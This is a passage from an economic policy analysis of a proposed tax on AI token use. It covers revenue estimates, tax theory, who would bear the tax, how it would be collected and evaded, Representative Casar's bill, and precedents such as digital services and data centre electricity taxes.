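Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million tokens. An ad valorem tax of 35% would add $3.50, and so would a specific tax of $3.50 per million tokens. If the price later fell to $1, the ad valorem tax would raise 35 cents per million tokens, and customers would have to use ten times as many tokens to keep revenue the same. The specific tax would still raise $3.50 per million tokens, but it would be 350% of the price, and Congress would have to keep lowering it to avoid driving customers away. A specific tax would also raise the prices of cheap models by the largest percentage. For a model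 priced at 50 cents per million tokens, the tax would be seven times the price.

Bridgewater's percentage rate avoids that problem but exposes the government's revenue to price wars. Jensen lists competition from cheaper models as a threat to the laboratories, and it would threaten the tax equally. If developers halved prices and use rose by only 50%, spending and revenue would both fall by a quarter.

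Elasticity also determines whether spending grows when prices fall. It grows only if elasticity is above 1, because use then rises by more than enough to make up for the lower price. If Bridgewater expects cheap tokens to create a $1.7 trillion market, it is assuming that customers respond strongly to price, so it could not reasonably also assume that they would keep buying as much when a tax raised prices by 35%. Bridgewater could avoid this contradiction by attributing the growth to better models, since people will pay for abilities that did not exist before. The estimate would then depend on technical progress continuing to produce work that customers value at current prices.

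### What the government would gain

The US Congress's official estimators count only part of the revenue from an excise tax (a tax on a particular good or service) as a gain to the budget. They assume the size of the economy stays the same, so money that businesses pay in excise tax is no longer available for wages and profits, and the government collects less income and payroll tax. The estimators have traditionally reduced excise revenue by about 25% for this reason, and they now update the percentage every year. With a 25% reduction, $600 billion from the token tax would improve the budget by $450 billion.

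The next table applies this offset to several annual estimates for 2030. The rate is 35% in every row except the last. For comparison, the table uses figures from the blog post *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition*, which reports that the federal government collected about $1.58 trillion in payroll tax and $484 billion in corporate income tax in fiscal year 2025.

| Assumptions for 2030 | Tax collected | Gain after offset | Gain as share of payroll tax | Gain as share of corporate tax |
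|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.7 trillion market, no fall in use | $600 billion | $450 billion | 28% | 93% |
| $1.7 trillion market, elasticity of 1 | $444 billion | $333 billion | 21% | 69% |
| $1.7 trillion market, elasticity of 2 | $329 billion | $247 billion | 16% | 51% |
| $1 trillion market, elasticity of 1 | $262 billion | $197 billion | 12% | 41% |
| $280 billion market (OpenAI's forecast for itself), no fall in use | $98 billion | $74 billion | 5% | 15% |
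| $1.7 trillion market, no fall in use, 3% rate | $51 billion | $39 billion | 2% | 8% |

Payroll and corporate tax receipts will probably be higher by 2030, so these percentages would be somewhat smaller. No row accounts for untaxed use or evasion. Even so, a token tax on a $1 trillion market would be a major source of federal revenue and could fund large purchases of shares. It would fall far short of replacing the payroll tax under any of these assumptions.

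According to the same blog post, the payroll tax and the $1.95 trillion that employers withheld from wages for income tax add up to about 27% of all wages. A 27% tax on AI spending would therefore roughly match the federal tax on wages. On a $1.7 trillion market, it would collect about $463 billion if use didn't fall. State income taxes could account for part of the remaining eight percentage points of Bridgewater's rate.

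Equal rates would not bring in the same revenue, however, because companies replace workers with AI mainly when it is cheaper. On $1,000 of wages, the federal government collects about $270. If a company pays $200 for AI to do the same work, a 35% token tax brings in $70. The company saves $730, and if it keeps all of that as profit, the 21% corporate tax brings in another $153. The government collects $223 in total, $47 less than it did from the wages.

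The loss would disappear if the worker found another job at similar pay, and it would grow if the company passed its savings on to customers through lower prices. A $1.7 trillion market is most likely if AI replaces a great deal of paid work. The government would then need some of the token tax to replace lost income and payroll taxes, leaving less than the headline figure to spend on shares.

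## What economic theory says about taxing AI use

Bridgewater wants governments to stop taxing AI's work more lightly than people's. If an employee and an AI service would each do a job for $1,000 before tax, the employer's half of payroll tax raises the cost of the employee to $1,076.50, and a 7.65% token tax would raise the cost of the AI service to the same amount. A 35% token tax would raise it to $1,350, which is $273.50 more than the employee would cost.

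But the employee pays tax too. Federal payroll and withheld income tax come to about 27% of all wages, which would leave this employee with about $807. The company therefore pays a third more than the employee receives. A 35% token tax would put almost the same gap between what customers pay for AI and what developers keep, so Bridgewater's rate is close to parity if income tax counts. (A 27% token tax would fall short, because the 27% is a share of wages before deductions, while a token tax is a percentage of what the seller keeps.)

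This gap can lead companies to choose the more wasteful option. If the employee would do the job for $807 without taxes, using a $900 AI service instead wastes $93. The company buys the service today because the employee costs it $1,076.50. With a 35% tax on AI, it would buy the service only if the pre-tax price were below $797, which is close to the efficient cutoff of $807.

| Taxes on work that count towards parity | Matching token tax |
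|---|---|
| Employer's half of payroll tax | 7.65% |
| Both halves of payroll tax | 17% |
| Payroll tax and federal income tax | 33% |
| The same, if 40% of the price of AI goes on people's pay | 20% |

The last row accounts for the wages included in the price of AI. Developers and their suppliers employ engineers, chip designers and builders, who pay tax on their wages. If their pay made up 40% of a $1,000 bill, the price would already include about $100 of tax on work, and a 20% token tax would cover the rest. Payroll tax also entitles workers to a pension and health care in old age, so counting all of it as a burden overstates the tax rate AI should match.

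Taxing AI like labor makes sense only where AI replaces a worker. If an employee who earns $1,000 uses $200 of AI to do their job, a 35% tax on the AI adds $70 to the cost of employing them. The tax would also not cover other substitutes for an employee, such as ordinary software, factory machinery or a contractor abroad. A company that gave up AI because of the tax might send the job overseas.

### Whether US tax law favours automation

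Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated effective tax rates, which account for deductions as well as the rates set by law. They put the rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to 5% after Congress cut taxes in 2017. About half the fall came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

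By their estimate, the best rates for the country would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Labour should be taxed less because other problems in the job market already keep employment too low. Moving to those rates would raise employment by 4%, but overall welfare would rise by the equivalent of only 0.38% of consumption.

The most generous deduction, called full expensing, lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. It began to shrink in 2023, but a 2025 law restored it permanently. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) compares a company that borrows to buy a $500,000 machine and repays the loan over ten years with one that pays an employee $500,000 over the same period. The first company deducts the full $500,000 at once, while the second deducts the pay year by year. At the 21% corporate tax rate and 5% interest,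 the earlier deduction is worth about $20,000, or 4% of the machine's price.

Michel (2026), who directs tax research at the libertarian Cato Institute, replies in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* that figures showing a lower tax on capital mostly reflect accounting timing. Michel puts the top federal rate at about 40% on income from both capital and labor. Of $100 in profit, corporate tax takes $21, and a wealthy shareholder can owe nearly $19 on the rest. Michel also regards deducting the cost of machines immediately as equal treatment. That view is reasonable for a company that pays cash, since it deducts both machines and wages when it pays for them.

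The two sides are measuring different things. Corporate tax with full expensing hardly affects a company's decision about an ordinary investment, as the low effective rates imply, but it still takes 21% of exceptional profits. Suppose a company spends $1,000 on chips and saves $210 in tax by deducting them at once, so its own outlay is $790. If the chips bring in $1,100 a year later and are then worthless, the company pays $231 in tax and keeps $869. Its return is 10%, the same as without any tax. If the chips bring in $2,000 instead, the government receives $420 for the $210 it gave up.

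Michel's 40% also assumes a shareholder who pays the top rate in full. Pension funds usually pay no tax on their investments, and people who never sell their shares pay no capital gains tax.

Full expensing doesn't directly favour AI over hiring for a business that buys AI by the token, because the business deducts its AI bill as it pays, just as it deducts wages. The benefit goes to the owners of data centres and reaches customers only if it lowers AI prices. Congress could remove this benefit without taxing AI use by bringing back slower deductions, one of the options that Wamhoff and colleagues describe.

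Critics also dispute how much harm automation does. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2020) warned that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. Acemoglu and colleagues describe self-checkout machines as replacing cashiers without making them more productive. The Tax Foundation, which favours low rates and broad tax bases, objects that this ignores the useful work cashiers can do once they leave the till. The objection is strongest when displaced workers soon find jobs of similar value and weakest in a recession.

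### Why economists avoid taxing business inputs

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that even a government that has to use imperfect taxes should leave companies free to choose the cheapest way to produce things. This result, known as production efficiency, implies that the government should tax what people buy and earn, but not what businesses buy from one another.

Suppose an advertising agency can do a task with $100 of AI or $120 of older software. A 35% tax raises the cost of AI to $135, so the agency switches to the older software. The task now uses $20 more of society's resources, and the government collects nothing. If the government taxed the finished advertisement instead, it would collect some money and the agency would keep using AI.

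A tax on inputs also accumulates along the supply chain. If a parts maker, a carmaker and a dealer all use AI, the price of a car includes three layers of token tax. For these reasons, economists such as Lee Lockwood of the University of Virginia would tax someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not a company that uses it for an advertising campaign, according to the New York Times article excerpted by TaxProf Blog. They would tax the company's profits instead.

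The waste from a tax grows faster than its rate. In a $1.7 trillion market with a price elasticity of 1, a 35% tax that developers passed on in full would raise $444 billion. It would also prevent some AI use that customers value at more than its cost, and the lost gains would total about $70 billion, or 16 cents per dollar raised. A 10% tax would waste about 5 cents per dollar raised.

This estimate assumes that companies would otherwise use the right amount of AI. If existing taxes make them automate too much, some of the apparent waste is a benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues make the general argument using a model in which a government that taxed labour and capital correctly would have no reason to discourage automation, as Diamond and Mirrlees found. But when labour taxes are too high, a company may replace a worker with a machine that saves it almost nothing. Preventing that costs the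 economy little and keeps a useful worker in a job.

Diamond and Mirrlees also assumed that a government could tax each kind of labour at its own rate. In practice, a cashier and a junior accountant who earn the same income pay the same tax, even if AI threatens only one of their jobs. A tax on AI could support the threatened worker's wages in a way that income tax cannot.

Their result also requires that the government can tax away pure profits, meaning profits beyond what investors need to earn. If AI developers make such profits and move them abroad on paper, the government may only be able to tax those profits by taxing sales.

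Finally, the market price of AI may leave out harm to other people. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses a model by Falk and Tsoukalas in which companies that lay off workers ignore the harm to other businesses, which lose those workers as customers. A tax could make companies take account of that loss. But central banks can also support spending by cutting interest rates, so the argument for a tax is strongest when they cannot cut rates far enough or when displaced workers cannot move into growing industries.

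### How large a tax the models support

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles modeled an economy in which robots replace people in routine jobs. Older workers are stuck in those jobs, while young people can still choose other careers. A robot tax is worthwhile in their model because it supports the wages of older workers who cannot switch jobs. Once those workers retire, the best tax is zero, because keeping it would draw young people into jobs that machines do better. Their argument supports a temporary tax, but the published accounts of Bridgewater's plan give no end date.

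Costinot and Werning estimated from evidence on how robots affect people at different wage levels that the United States, given its existing income taxes, should tax robots at 1% to 3.7% of their value. A tax on the price of a machine raises the cost of using it by about the same percentage, so Bridgewater's 35% token tax is more than nine times their highest estimate. They also found that the best tax rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

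These models may not suit generative AI. Industrial robots mostly displaced factory workers on low and middling wages, so in the models a robot tax narrows the gap between rich and poor. The occupations most exposed to AI tend to pay more. If AI lowers the pay of lawyers and programmers relative to everyone else, a tax that protects their wages could increase inequality. Taxing high incomes or the owners of AI would then be a better way to redistribute than taxing AI use.

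Acemoglu and colleagues reach a higher figure because they are trying to raise employment rather than redistribute income. In their model, the best automation tax would be 10.15% if Congress left other taxes alone. Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%, and employment would rise by 1.14%. Under a 35% token tax, AI would have to be at least 26% cheaper than a worker before a company replaced anyone.

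Their automation tax would also be much narrower than a token tax, because it would apply to machines only in tasks where people have a comparative advantage. A token tax would apply equally to an AI that barely outperforms a human clerk, an AI that finds errors no human would notice, and an AI that helps a clerk work faster.

A tax only on AI that replaces workers would be very hard to write. A law firm may hire fewer juniors without dismissing anyone, as Wamhoff and colleagues point out, and a new company that never employed people has no jobs to cut. A token tax would treat that company and its older rivals the same, but it would also fall on many harmless uses, which is a reason to keep the rate low.

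If AI does a $1,000 job for $200, none of these rates would make it worth hiring a person instead. The tax would then cause little waste and mostly move money from AI companies or their customers to the government. So a high rate is easiest to defend where AI is far cheaper than people, but that is also where it would do the least to protect employment.

### Who would bear the tax

The law can require the developer to pay the tax, but who ends up poorer depends on how easily customers can use less AI and how easily developers can sell their computing capacity for other uses or build less of it.

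The table shows the effect of a 35% tax on AI use that costs $1,000 before the tax. Customers have a price elasticity of 1 in every row. The first column gives the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage increase in the amount of AI developers offer when the price they receive rises by 1%.

| Elasticity of supply | Customer pays | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | $1,000 | $741 |
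| 0.25 | $1,062 | $787 |
| 1 | $1,162 | $861 |
| 3 | $1,252 | $928 |
| Unlimited | $1,350 | $1,000 |

During a shortage of compute, the upper rows are more realistic because developers have already paid for their chips and would rather earn less from them than leave them idle. Over several years they can build fewer data centres, so more of the tax would reach customers. Companies that sell access to open-weight models compete mainly on price and have little profit to give up, so they would probably pass on most of the tax from the start.

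*AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) models a case in which AI producers bear the entire tax. Competition keeps the price buyers pay equal to the value of what the AI produces, so a tax reduces only what producers receive. They then supply less AI, which in the model is a loss with no offsetting benefit.

Business customers would pass on some of their share of the tax. They could charge more, accept lower profits, hold down pay or return some tasks to people. The tax might help workers whose jobs AI threatens and hurt those who rely on AI to do their jobs well. Households would pay through their own AI subscriptions and the prices of other goods.

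Any part of the tax that developers absorbed would lower their expected profits and therefore their share prices. The government could then buy more shares with each dollar, at the expense of existing shareholders. But if the tax continued after the giveaway, citizens would bear some of it as shareholders.

### If wages become a smaller part of the economy

Individual income tax and payroll tax bring in about five-sixths of federal revenue, mostly from earnings from work. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, as summarised by Irwin and colleagues, describe two stages through which AI could undermine this system. In the first, wages fall as a share of income but people still account for nearly all consumption, so governments can rely more on taxing it. In the second, AI systems use large amounts of resources for their own purposes. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly and decide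 how much they could take without stopping its growth.

Korinek and Lockwood also derive the most that a tax on labour could raise:

maximum revenue ÷ GDP = *s* ÷ (1 + *εs*)

Here *s* is labour's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If *ε* is 0.5 and labour's share is 54%, the limit is about 43% of GDP. If labour's share falls to 10%, the limit is under 10%, well below what the federal government now collects. Reaching these limits would require tax rates of 79% and 95%, so a government would want other revenue long before then.

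It is unclear how soon that might happen. Dynan and colleagues set out four scenarios for the next 30 years without saying how likely each one is. The table shows productivity growth on top of the 1.1% a year that the Congressional Budget Office expects.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income |
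| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth, from both work and capital |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth, from both work and capital |
| Capital gains and many jobs disappear for good | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth |

The first scenario gives little reason for a new tax. Federal debt would reach 136% of GDP after three decades instead of 175%. But most of that 39-point improvement comes from assuming that benefits and other public spending would grow more slowly than the economy, and only 2 points come from extra tax revenue. If Congress let spending keep pace with GDP, as it generally has outside the largest benefit programmes, much of the improvement would disappear.

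Even in the fourth scenario, where workers as a group receive none of the extra income, income from work does not collapse. The government could still collect payroll tax, but the tax would bring in a shrinking share of a growing economy. Congress would have good reason to raise more from capital or consumption as that share fell, and less reason to start with a very high rate.

Irwin and colleagues would act before the shift is obvious. They fear that governments which no longer depend on workers' taxes will lose interest in workers' welfare, as some oil-rich states have. Their own proposal could create a similar problem, since a government that lived on token tax revenue would depend on AI companies much as those states depend on oil. Giving citizens shares might help by leaving part of the income outside the government's control.

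They prefer token taxes to other taxes on automation because they think governments could audit them through cloud companies and collect them where people use AI, rather than where developers book their profits. They rate the risk to innovation as low. But they would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business buys from another. This avoids most of the production efficiency problem, but it could not do what Bridgewater wants, because companies replace workers with AI they buy as a business input. It would also leave out much of the spending behind any $600 billion estimate.

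### Taxes on profits, capital gains and consumption

Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, written for the Tax Foundation, argue that Congress should keep tax rates low and tax bases broad. The early United States taxed a few goods at ports and distilleries because those taxes were easy to collect. Better technology later let governments tax income and consumption generally. They say a token tax would reverse that progress and penalise companies that adopt AI. Bloomberg Opinion's *Taxing artificial intelligence would be a big mistake* accepts that AI may disrupt many jobs but calls slowing it down the wrong response.

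Supporters can reply that a broad tax on work is not neutral when companies can switch to an untaxed substitute. The parity calculation supports this reply for jobs that AI and people do at similar cost, but the objection remains for everything else the tax would cover.

Bunn and Muresiano also expect existing taxes to collect much of the gain from AI, since investors owe capital gains tax when they sell shares that have risen in price. But some investors never pay it, according to Wamhoff and colleagues, because they can hold the shares for life and the tax on the gain disappears when they die. Those who do sell usually pay a lower rate than people pay on wages. Congress could close these gaps without affecting any company's choice between AI and workers. But if it taxed gains every year, the government would have to value private companies, and share prices could fall after the rise had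 been taxed.

A tax on profits has similar advantages. With full expensing, it takes a share of exceptional profits without discouraging ordinary investment, and a developer that loses money owes nothing. But the federal government collected only about $452 billion in corporate tax in fiscal year 2025, according to the Treasury. Raising another $600 billion a year from the same profits would require a corporate tax rate of about 49%, which would give companies a much stronger incentive to report profits abroad. Larger AI profits would reduce the rate required.

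Some economists worry that taxing capital more heavily would leave workers with fewer tools and therefore lower wages. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that this reasoning will fail once AI and robots can replace people rather than assist them. According to the article on TaxProf Blog, Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, answers that it holds until machines have replaced workers completely. If Albrecht is right, a token tax could hurt many of the workers it is meant to protect, because tokens are among their tools.

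A general consumption tax would do the least damage to production. Americans spent roughly $21 trillion on consumption in 2025, so a tax of about 3% on all of it would raise $600 billion. If exemptions for things like rent and health care halved the base, the rate would need to be about 6%. Poorer households spend more of their income, so they would pay proportionately more, although the government could send some of the money back to them. The tax would raise money for shares but do nothing for parity, because it would apply equally to goods made by people and by AI.

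Congress could also pursue parity by cutting taxes on labour. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this would raise employment, and Michel supports cutting income and payroll taxes if Congress also cuts spending. In the example of the $1,000 job, ending the employer's half of payroll tax would make the employee and the AI service cost the company the same, without anyone having to count tokens. But it would cost the government about $790 billion a year, more than Bridgewater expects its token tax to raise.

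## How a tax on tokens would be collected

A government could base a token tax on the invoices that AI developers already send. The tax would be harder to collect where there is no invoice, or where the invoice doesn't show what the AI is worth.

Suppose an accounting firm asks a model to summarise a long contract, and the developer charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The developer's software splits the contract and the instruction into 10,000 input tokens, and the model produces 2,000 output tokens, so the request costs 4 cents. If the firm makes 100,000 such requests in a month, its bill is $4,000, and a 35% tax adds $1,400. The firm pays the developer $5,400, and the developer sends the $1,400 to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, as it would any other excise tax.

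Making the seller liable is easiest because a few companies make most of the sales. When a cloud company resells a developer's model, the customer would pay tax on tax unless Congress also exempted the developer's sale to the cloud company or gave a credit for the tax on it.

Irwin and colleagues propose a similar procedure, with a percentage added to the developer's token bill, but they would exempt the accounting firm because it is a business. Sellers would then need to know whether each customer was buying for business. Countries with value-added tax (VAT) use business registration numbers to identify such purchases, but these numbers work less well for a consultant who uses one subscription both for clients and to plan holidays.

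### Taxing tokens or taxing the price

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that anyone can say exactly what one token is. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," he says in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Wamhoff and colleagues raise a similar concern in their August brief for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP). Each developer defines its own tokens, so the same prompt may produce different counts in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Developers can also change their definitions, so the companies paying the tax would control how its base is measured.

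A developer could halve a per-token tax by making its tokens twice as long, without changing the service. The number of tokens also depends on the language of the text, so two people who ask the same question in different languages could owe different amounts. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different families of models to allow for this.

The larger problem is that tokens differ widely in value. In the hypothetical example below, a cheap model and an expensive one complete the same task, but the cheap one needs more attempts.

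| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $0.50 | $25 |
| Cost before tax | 2 cents | 20 cents |
| Tax at $3.50 per million tokens | 14 cents | 2.8 cents |
| Tax at 35% of the price | 0.7 cents | 7 cents |

The per-token tax is five times as high on the cheap model, although its work costs a tenth as much. The tax would push customers towards expensive models and hurt companies that compete on price.

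A per-token rate would also have to be tiny. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California in 2026, proposed charging large AI companies a fraction of a cent for every unit of data they process. If the unit is a token, a tax of even a hundredth of a cent would come to $100 per million tokens, four times the price of the expensive model in the table.

Congress would then have to decide how to tax input and output tokens. Developers usually charge several times more for output, so a tax that counted both equally would be hard on customers who feed in long documents and get short answers back. Many models also generate long passages of reasoning that the customer never sees and cannot count. Token use also depends on the type of work. According to Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, simple text uses fewer tokens than code, images or video.

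Bridgewater's proposed percentage tax avoids most of these problems where customers buy AI separately at a market price, because the price already reflects them. The IRS would check the developer's sales records, as it would for any tax on sales, and would not need to know how many tokens each payment covered.

### AI use without a price of its own

Much AI use doesn't fit that description. The table gives one possible rule for each of the main cases.

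| Type of use | Possible rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | Tax the use at the price of a similar paid service | The developer owes tax on users who pay it nothing |
| Flat subscription | Tax the whole fee | Light and heavy users pay the same tax |
| AI inside other software | Tax the extra charge for AI | Sellers can stop charging extra |
| A company's use of its own model | Tax what an outside customer would pay | There may be no outside customers |

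Subscriptions are the simplest of these to tax by percentage. A $20 monthly fee would carry $7 of tax at Bridgewater's rate. A per-token tax could exceed the fee. At $3.50 per million tokens, a programmer who used 10 million tokens a month would owe $35.

The tax is harder to calculate when AI is bundled with other software. If an office suite costs $20 without AI and $30 with it, the government could tax the $10 difference at 35% and collect $3.50. The seller could respond by offering only the $30 version and attributing $1 of the price to AI, which would cut the tax to 35 cents. Taxing the full $30 would prevent this, but most of the tax would then fall on word processing and email.

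Congress could instead tax the tokens that the software company buys from an AI developer. But Microsoft and Google build their own models and use them in their own software. Unless the tax also covered that internal use, they would gain a large advantage over rivals that have to buy AI from someone else.

### Ways around the tax

A company that spends $1 million a year on a developer's models would owe $350,000 in tax under Bridgewater's plan. It could save money by running an open-weight model itself, as long as that cost less than $1.35 million a year and the model did the work well enough. If it rented the chips from a cloud company, the government could tax the rental. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from Vanderbilt University, includes cloud computing taxes among its options. If the company owned the chips, there would be no payment to tax after it bought them.

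The servers needed for the largest open-weight models can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Big companies with steady demand could therefore escape the tax most easily, and they are also the customers most able to pay it.

A token tax could also cover foreign developers. A tax on sales to Americans depends on where the customer is, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its data centre to Canada. Countries with VAT already make foreign sellers of digital services register and pay. American states also require businesses to pay the tax on a purchase themselves when an out-of-state seller has not collected it, and Congress could apply the same rule to tokens bought from abroad.

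Multinational customers have a better way to avoid the tax. An American company's Irish subsidiary could buy the tokens and send the finished work to head office. The invoice would show an Irish customer, so the IRS would have to find out who used the results. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warns in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that taxed AI "goes elsewhere". For a tax on sales, the main danger is that customers will move their work abroad.

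Related companies can also set artificial prices. If one group owned an AI developer and a bank, the developer could charge the bank $1 million for AI use worth $10 million, reducing the tax from $3.5 million to $350,000. Tax authorities normally respond by calculating the tax from the price that unrelated companies would agree on. This is practical if the developer sells the same model to others, but not if it built the model only for the bank. Disputes over pricing between related companies can last for decades. In 2023, Microsoft disclosed that the IRS was seeking $28.9 billion in additional tax for 2004 to 2013, mostly over how the company had divided its profits among its subsidiaries.

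### How auditors could check the figures

Irwin and colleagues propose audits in which the cloud company that runs a developer's model would keep its own record of token use, and the tax authority would compare it with the developer's return. If the authority could not determine the count from those records, it would charge the developer for the average token use for that type of model. As a last resort, outside auditors would examine the model and how it generates text.

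A dishonest developer could defeat the outside check by reporting a way of splitting the same text into fewer tokens, secretly running a cheaper model than the one it declared, or leaving out hidden reasoning. Average charges would limit the damage but not remove it. If the average answer took 1,000 tokens and a developer's answers took 5,000, a charge based on the average would cover only a fifth of its use.

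The proposal takes the idea of average charges from Norway, which taxes oil companies on an official price instead of the one they report. Officials can check that price against the world oil market. But AI models change every few months, so the averages would need constant revision.

Irwin and colleagues say that only the last resort would work at present, because the two easier methods are unsolved research problems. Developers would also resist this method most, since it exposes trade secrets. Researchers might improve the easier methods by putting hidden statistical marks in a model's output or by using secure hardware to certify the token count as the model runs. For companies that run models on their own hardware, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips. However, knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal how much taxable work it does.

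Google, Microsoft and Amazon would also have a conflict of interest, because they are both cloud companies and AI developers. Irwin and colleagues would give such companies the same duties as everyone else, so each would be checking itself.

This matters more for a tax per token than for a percentage tax on the price. To evade a percentage tax on an ordinary sale, a developer would have to hide the customer's payment. Business customers deduct their AI bills from their taxable profits, so the IRS could compare their records with the developer's.

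### Greg Casar's bill

Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a token tax in the House on 6 August 2026, two days after Bridgewater published its paper. The bill went to the committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, according to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Three Democrats had cosponsored it by late August, and the House has not voted on it.

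The fullest account of its terms is PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation. The tax would apply to certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. Each year a company would owe the larger of two amounts:

- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes
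- 3% of what it receives for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies

Some research and non-profit uses would be exempt. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5% by the U-4 measure, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none. The tax's rules on taxable transactions would take effect a year after the bill became law, whatever the unemployment rate.

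For open-weight models, the company using the model would pay, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). That condition would be hard to enforce because a company could say it had adopted the model to improve its service, and the IRS would have to prove otherwise.

Casar says in an interview reprinted as MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026) that taxing the higher of two measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining the token. Casar had proposed measuring tokens and computing power instead in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* in May. Redefining the token is already mostly pointless because the bill uses market value, and a token twice as long would be worth twice as much. The two measures are more useful when a company receives little or no money for its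 AI.

The tax based on tokens is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's taxable receipts. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI services and gives away chatbot use worth another $10 billion. Its tax would be $300 million based on receipts and $400 million based on tokens, so it would pay $400 million. This assumes that free use counts. PRIA describes the base as tokens processed, whereas Casar's office refers to tokens that companies sell, which would exclude free chatbot use.

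All the revenue would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, modelled on the New Deal agency that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. It would give grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools and non-profits to create jobs in fields such as child care and construction. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training.

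| | Casar's bill | Bridgewater's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2% of token value or 3% of receipts, whichever raises more | 35% |
| Who pays | Large AI companies and some users of open-weight models | Not specified in press accounts |
| Effect of unemployment | Rate rises | None reported |
| Use of revenue | Grants for jobs and training | Shares for citizens, and possibly tax cuts and help for displaced workers |
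| Status | In committee | No sponsor reported |

Casar's tax would collect $300 million on $10 billion of ordinary sales, and Bridgewater's would collect $3.5 billion. The higher rate would make avoidance far more profitable. A company that avoided the tax on $100 million of sales would save $3 million under Casar's bill and $35 million under Bridgewater's plan, enough to pay for a lot of legal and engineering work. Bridgewater would therefore need stricter rules than Casar's on related companies and open-weight models, but none appear in press accounts of its plan.

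### Experience with digital services and cloud taxes

The closest precedents are digital services taxes, which several countries charge on the revenue of large internet companies. Since April 2020 Britain has charged the largest search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces 2% of their revenue from British users. The tax raised about £358 million in its first year, 30% more than the government had forecast. The National Audit Office found that five corporate groups paid about 90% of it.

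Britain's 2% tax on technology companies' revenue suggests that a government can collect such a tax from a handful of companies without much trouble. It also shows how quickly companies pass the tax on, since Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2% within months. The tax covers the fees Amazon charges other sellers but not Amazon's own retail sales. That gap may be tolerable at 2%, but at 35% companies would restructure their businesses to take advantage of it.

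Irwin and colleagues point out that the United States threatened tariffs on countries that taxed its internet companies. Canada cancelled its own 3% tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. An American token tax would not face that threat, but it would make it harder for the US government to object if other countries taxed their citizens' use of American models.

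Chicago taxes cloud software at a higher rate under an old tax on leased property. The rate was 9% from 2021 and rose to 11% in 2025. The city expected the two-point increase to bring in about $128 million a year, which implies about $6.4 billion of taxable spending, including car and equipment leases. A company whose employees use the software both inside and outside Chicago owes tax only on the use in Chicago. Customers therefore have to work out where they use the software, as American companies with foreign offices would under a token tax.

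Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation would rather extend existing VATs to digital services they don't cover. Businesses can normally reclaim VAT on what they buy, so most of the burden would fall on households. The approach is also of little immediate use to Congress because the United States has no federal VAT.

### Taxing electricity instead

Electricity is much easier to measure than AI use. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, began taxing the electricity they use on 1 July 2026 at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that drew a steady 100 megawatts would owe about $9.6 million a year. If it sold $1 billion of AI services that year, a 35% token tax would collect $350 million.

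Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), electricity suppliers list the tax on the data centre's bill. Wamhoff and colleagues warn that an energy tax could miss power generated on site, which utilities don't monitor. Virginia's law requires operators to report the electricity they generate for themselves to the state's environmental agency every quarter and pay the same rate on it.

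Virginia made its first collection in September, so there is not yet a full year of receipts. The state can keep no more than $600 million a year and must refund the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Operators would reach that limit if they used about 55 billion kilowatt-hours in a year. The Electric Power Research Institute estimates that the state's data centres used about 34 billion in 2023, which would have raised roughly $370 million. At 70 billion kilowatt-hours, operators would pay $770 million and get $170 million back.

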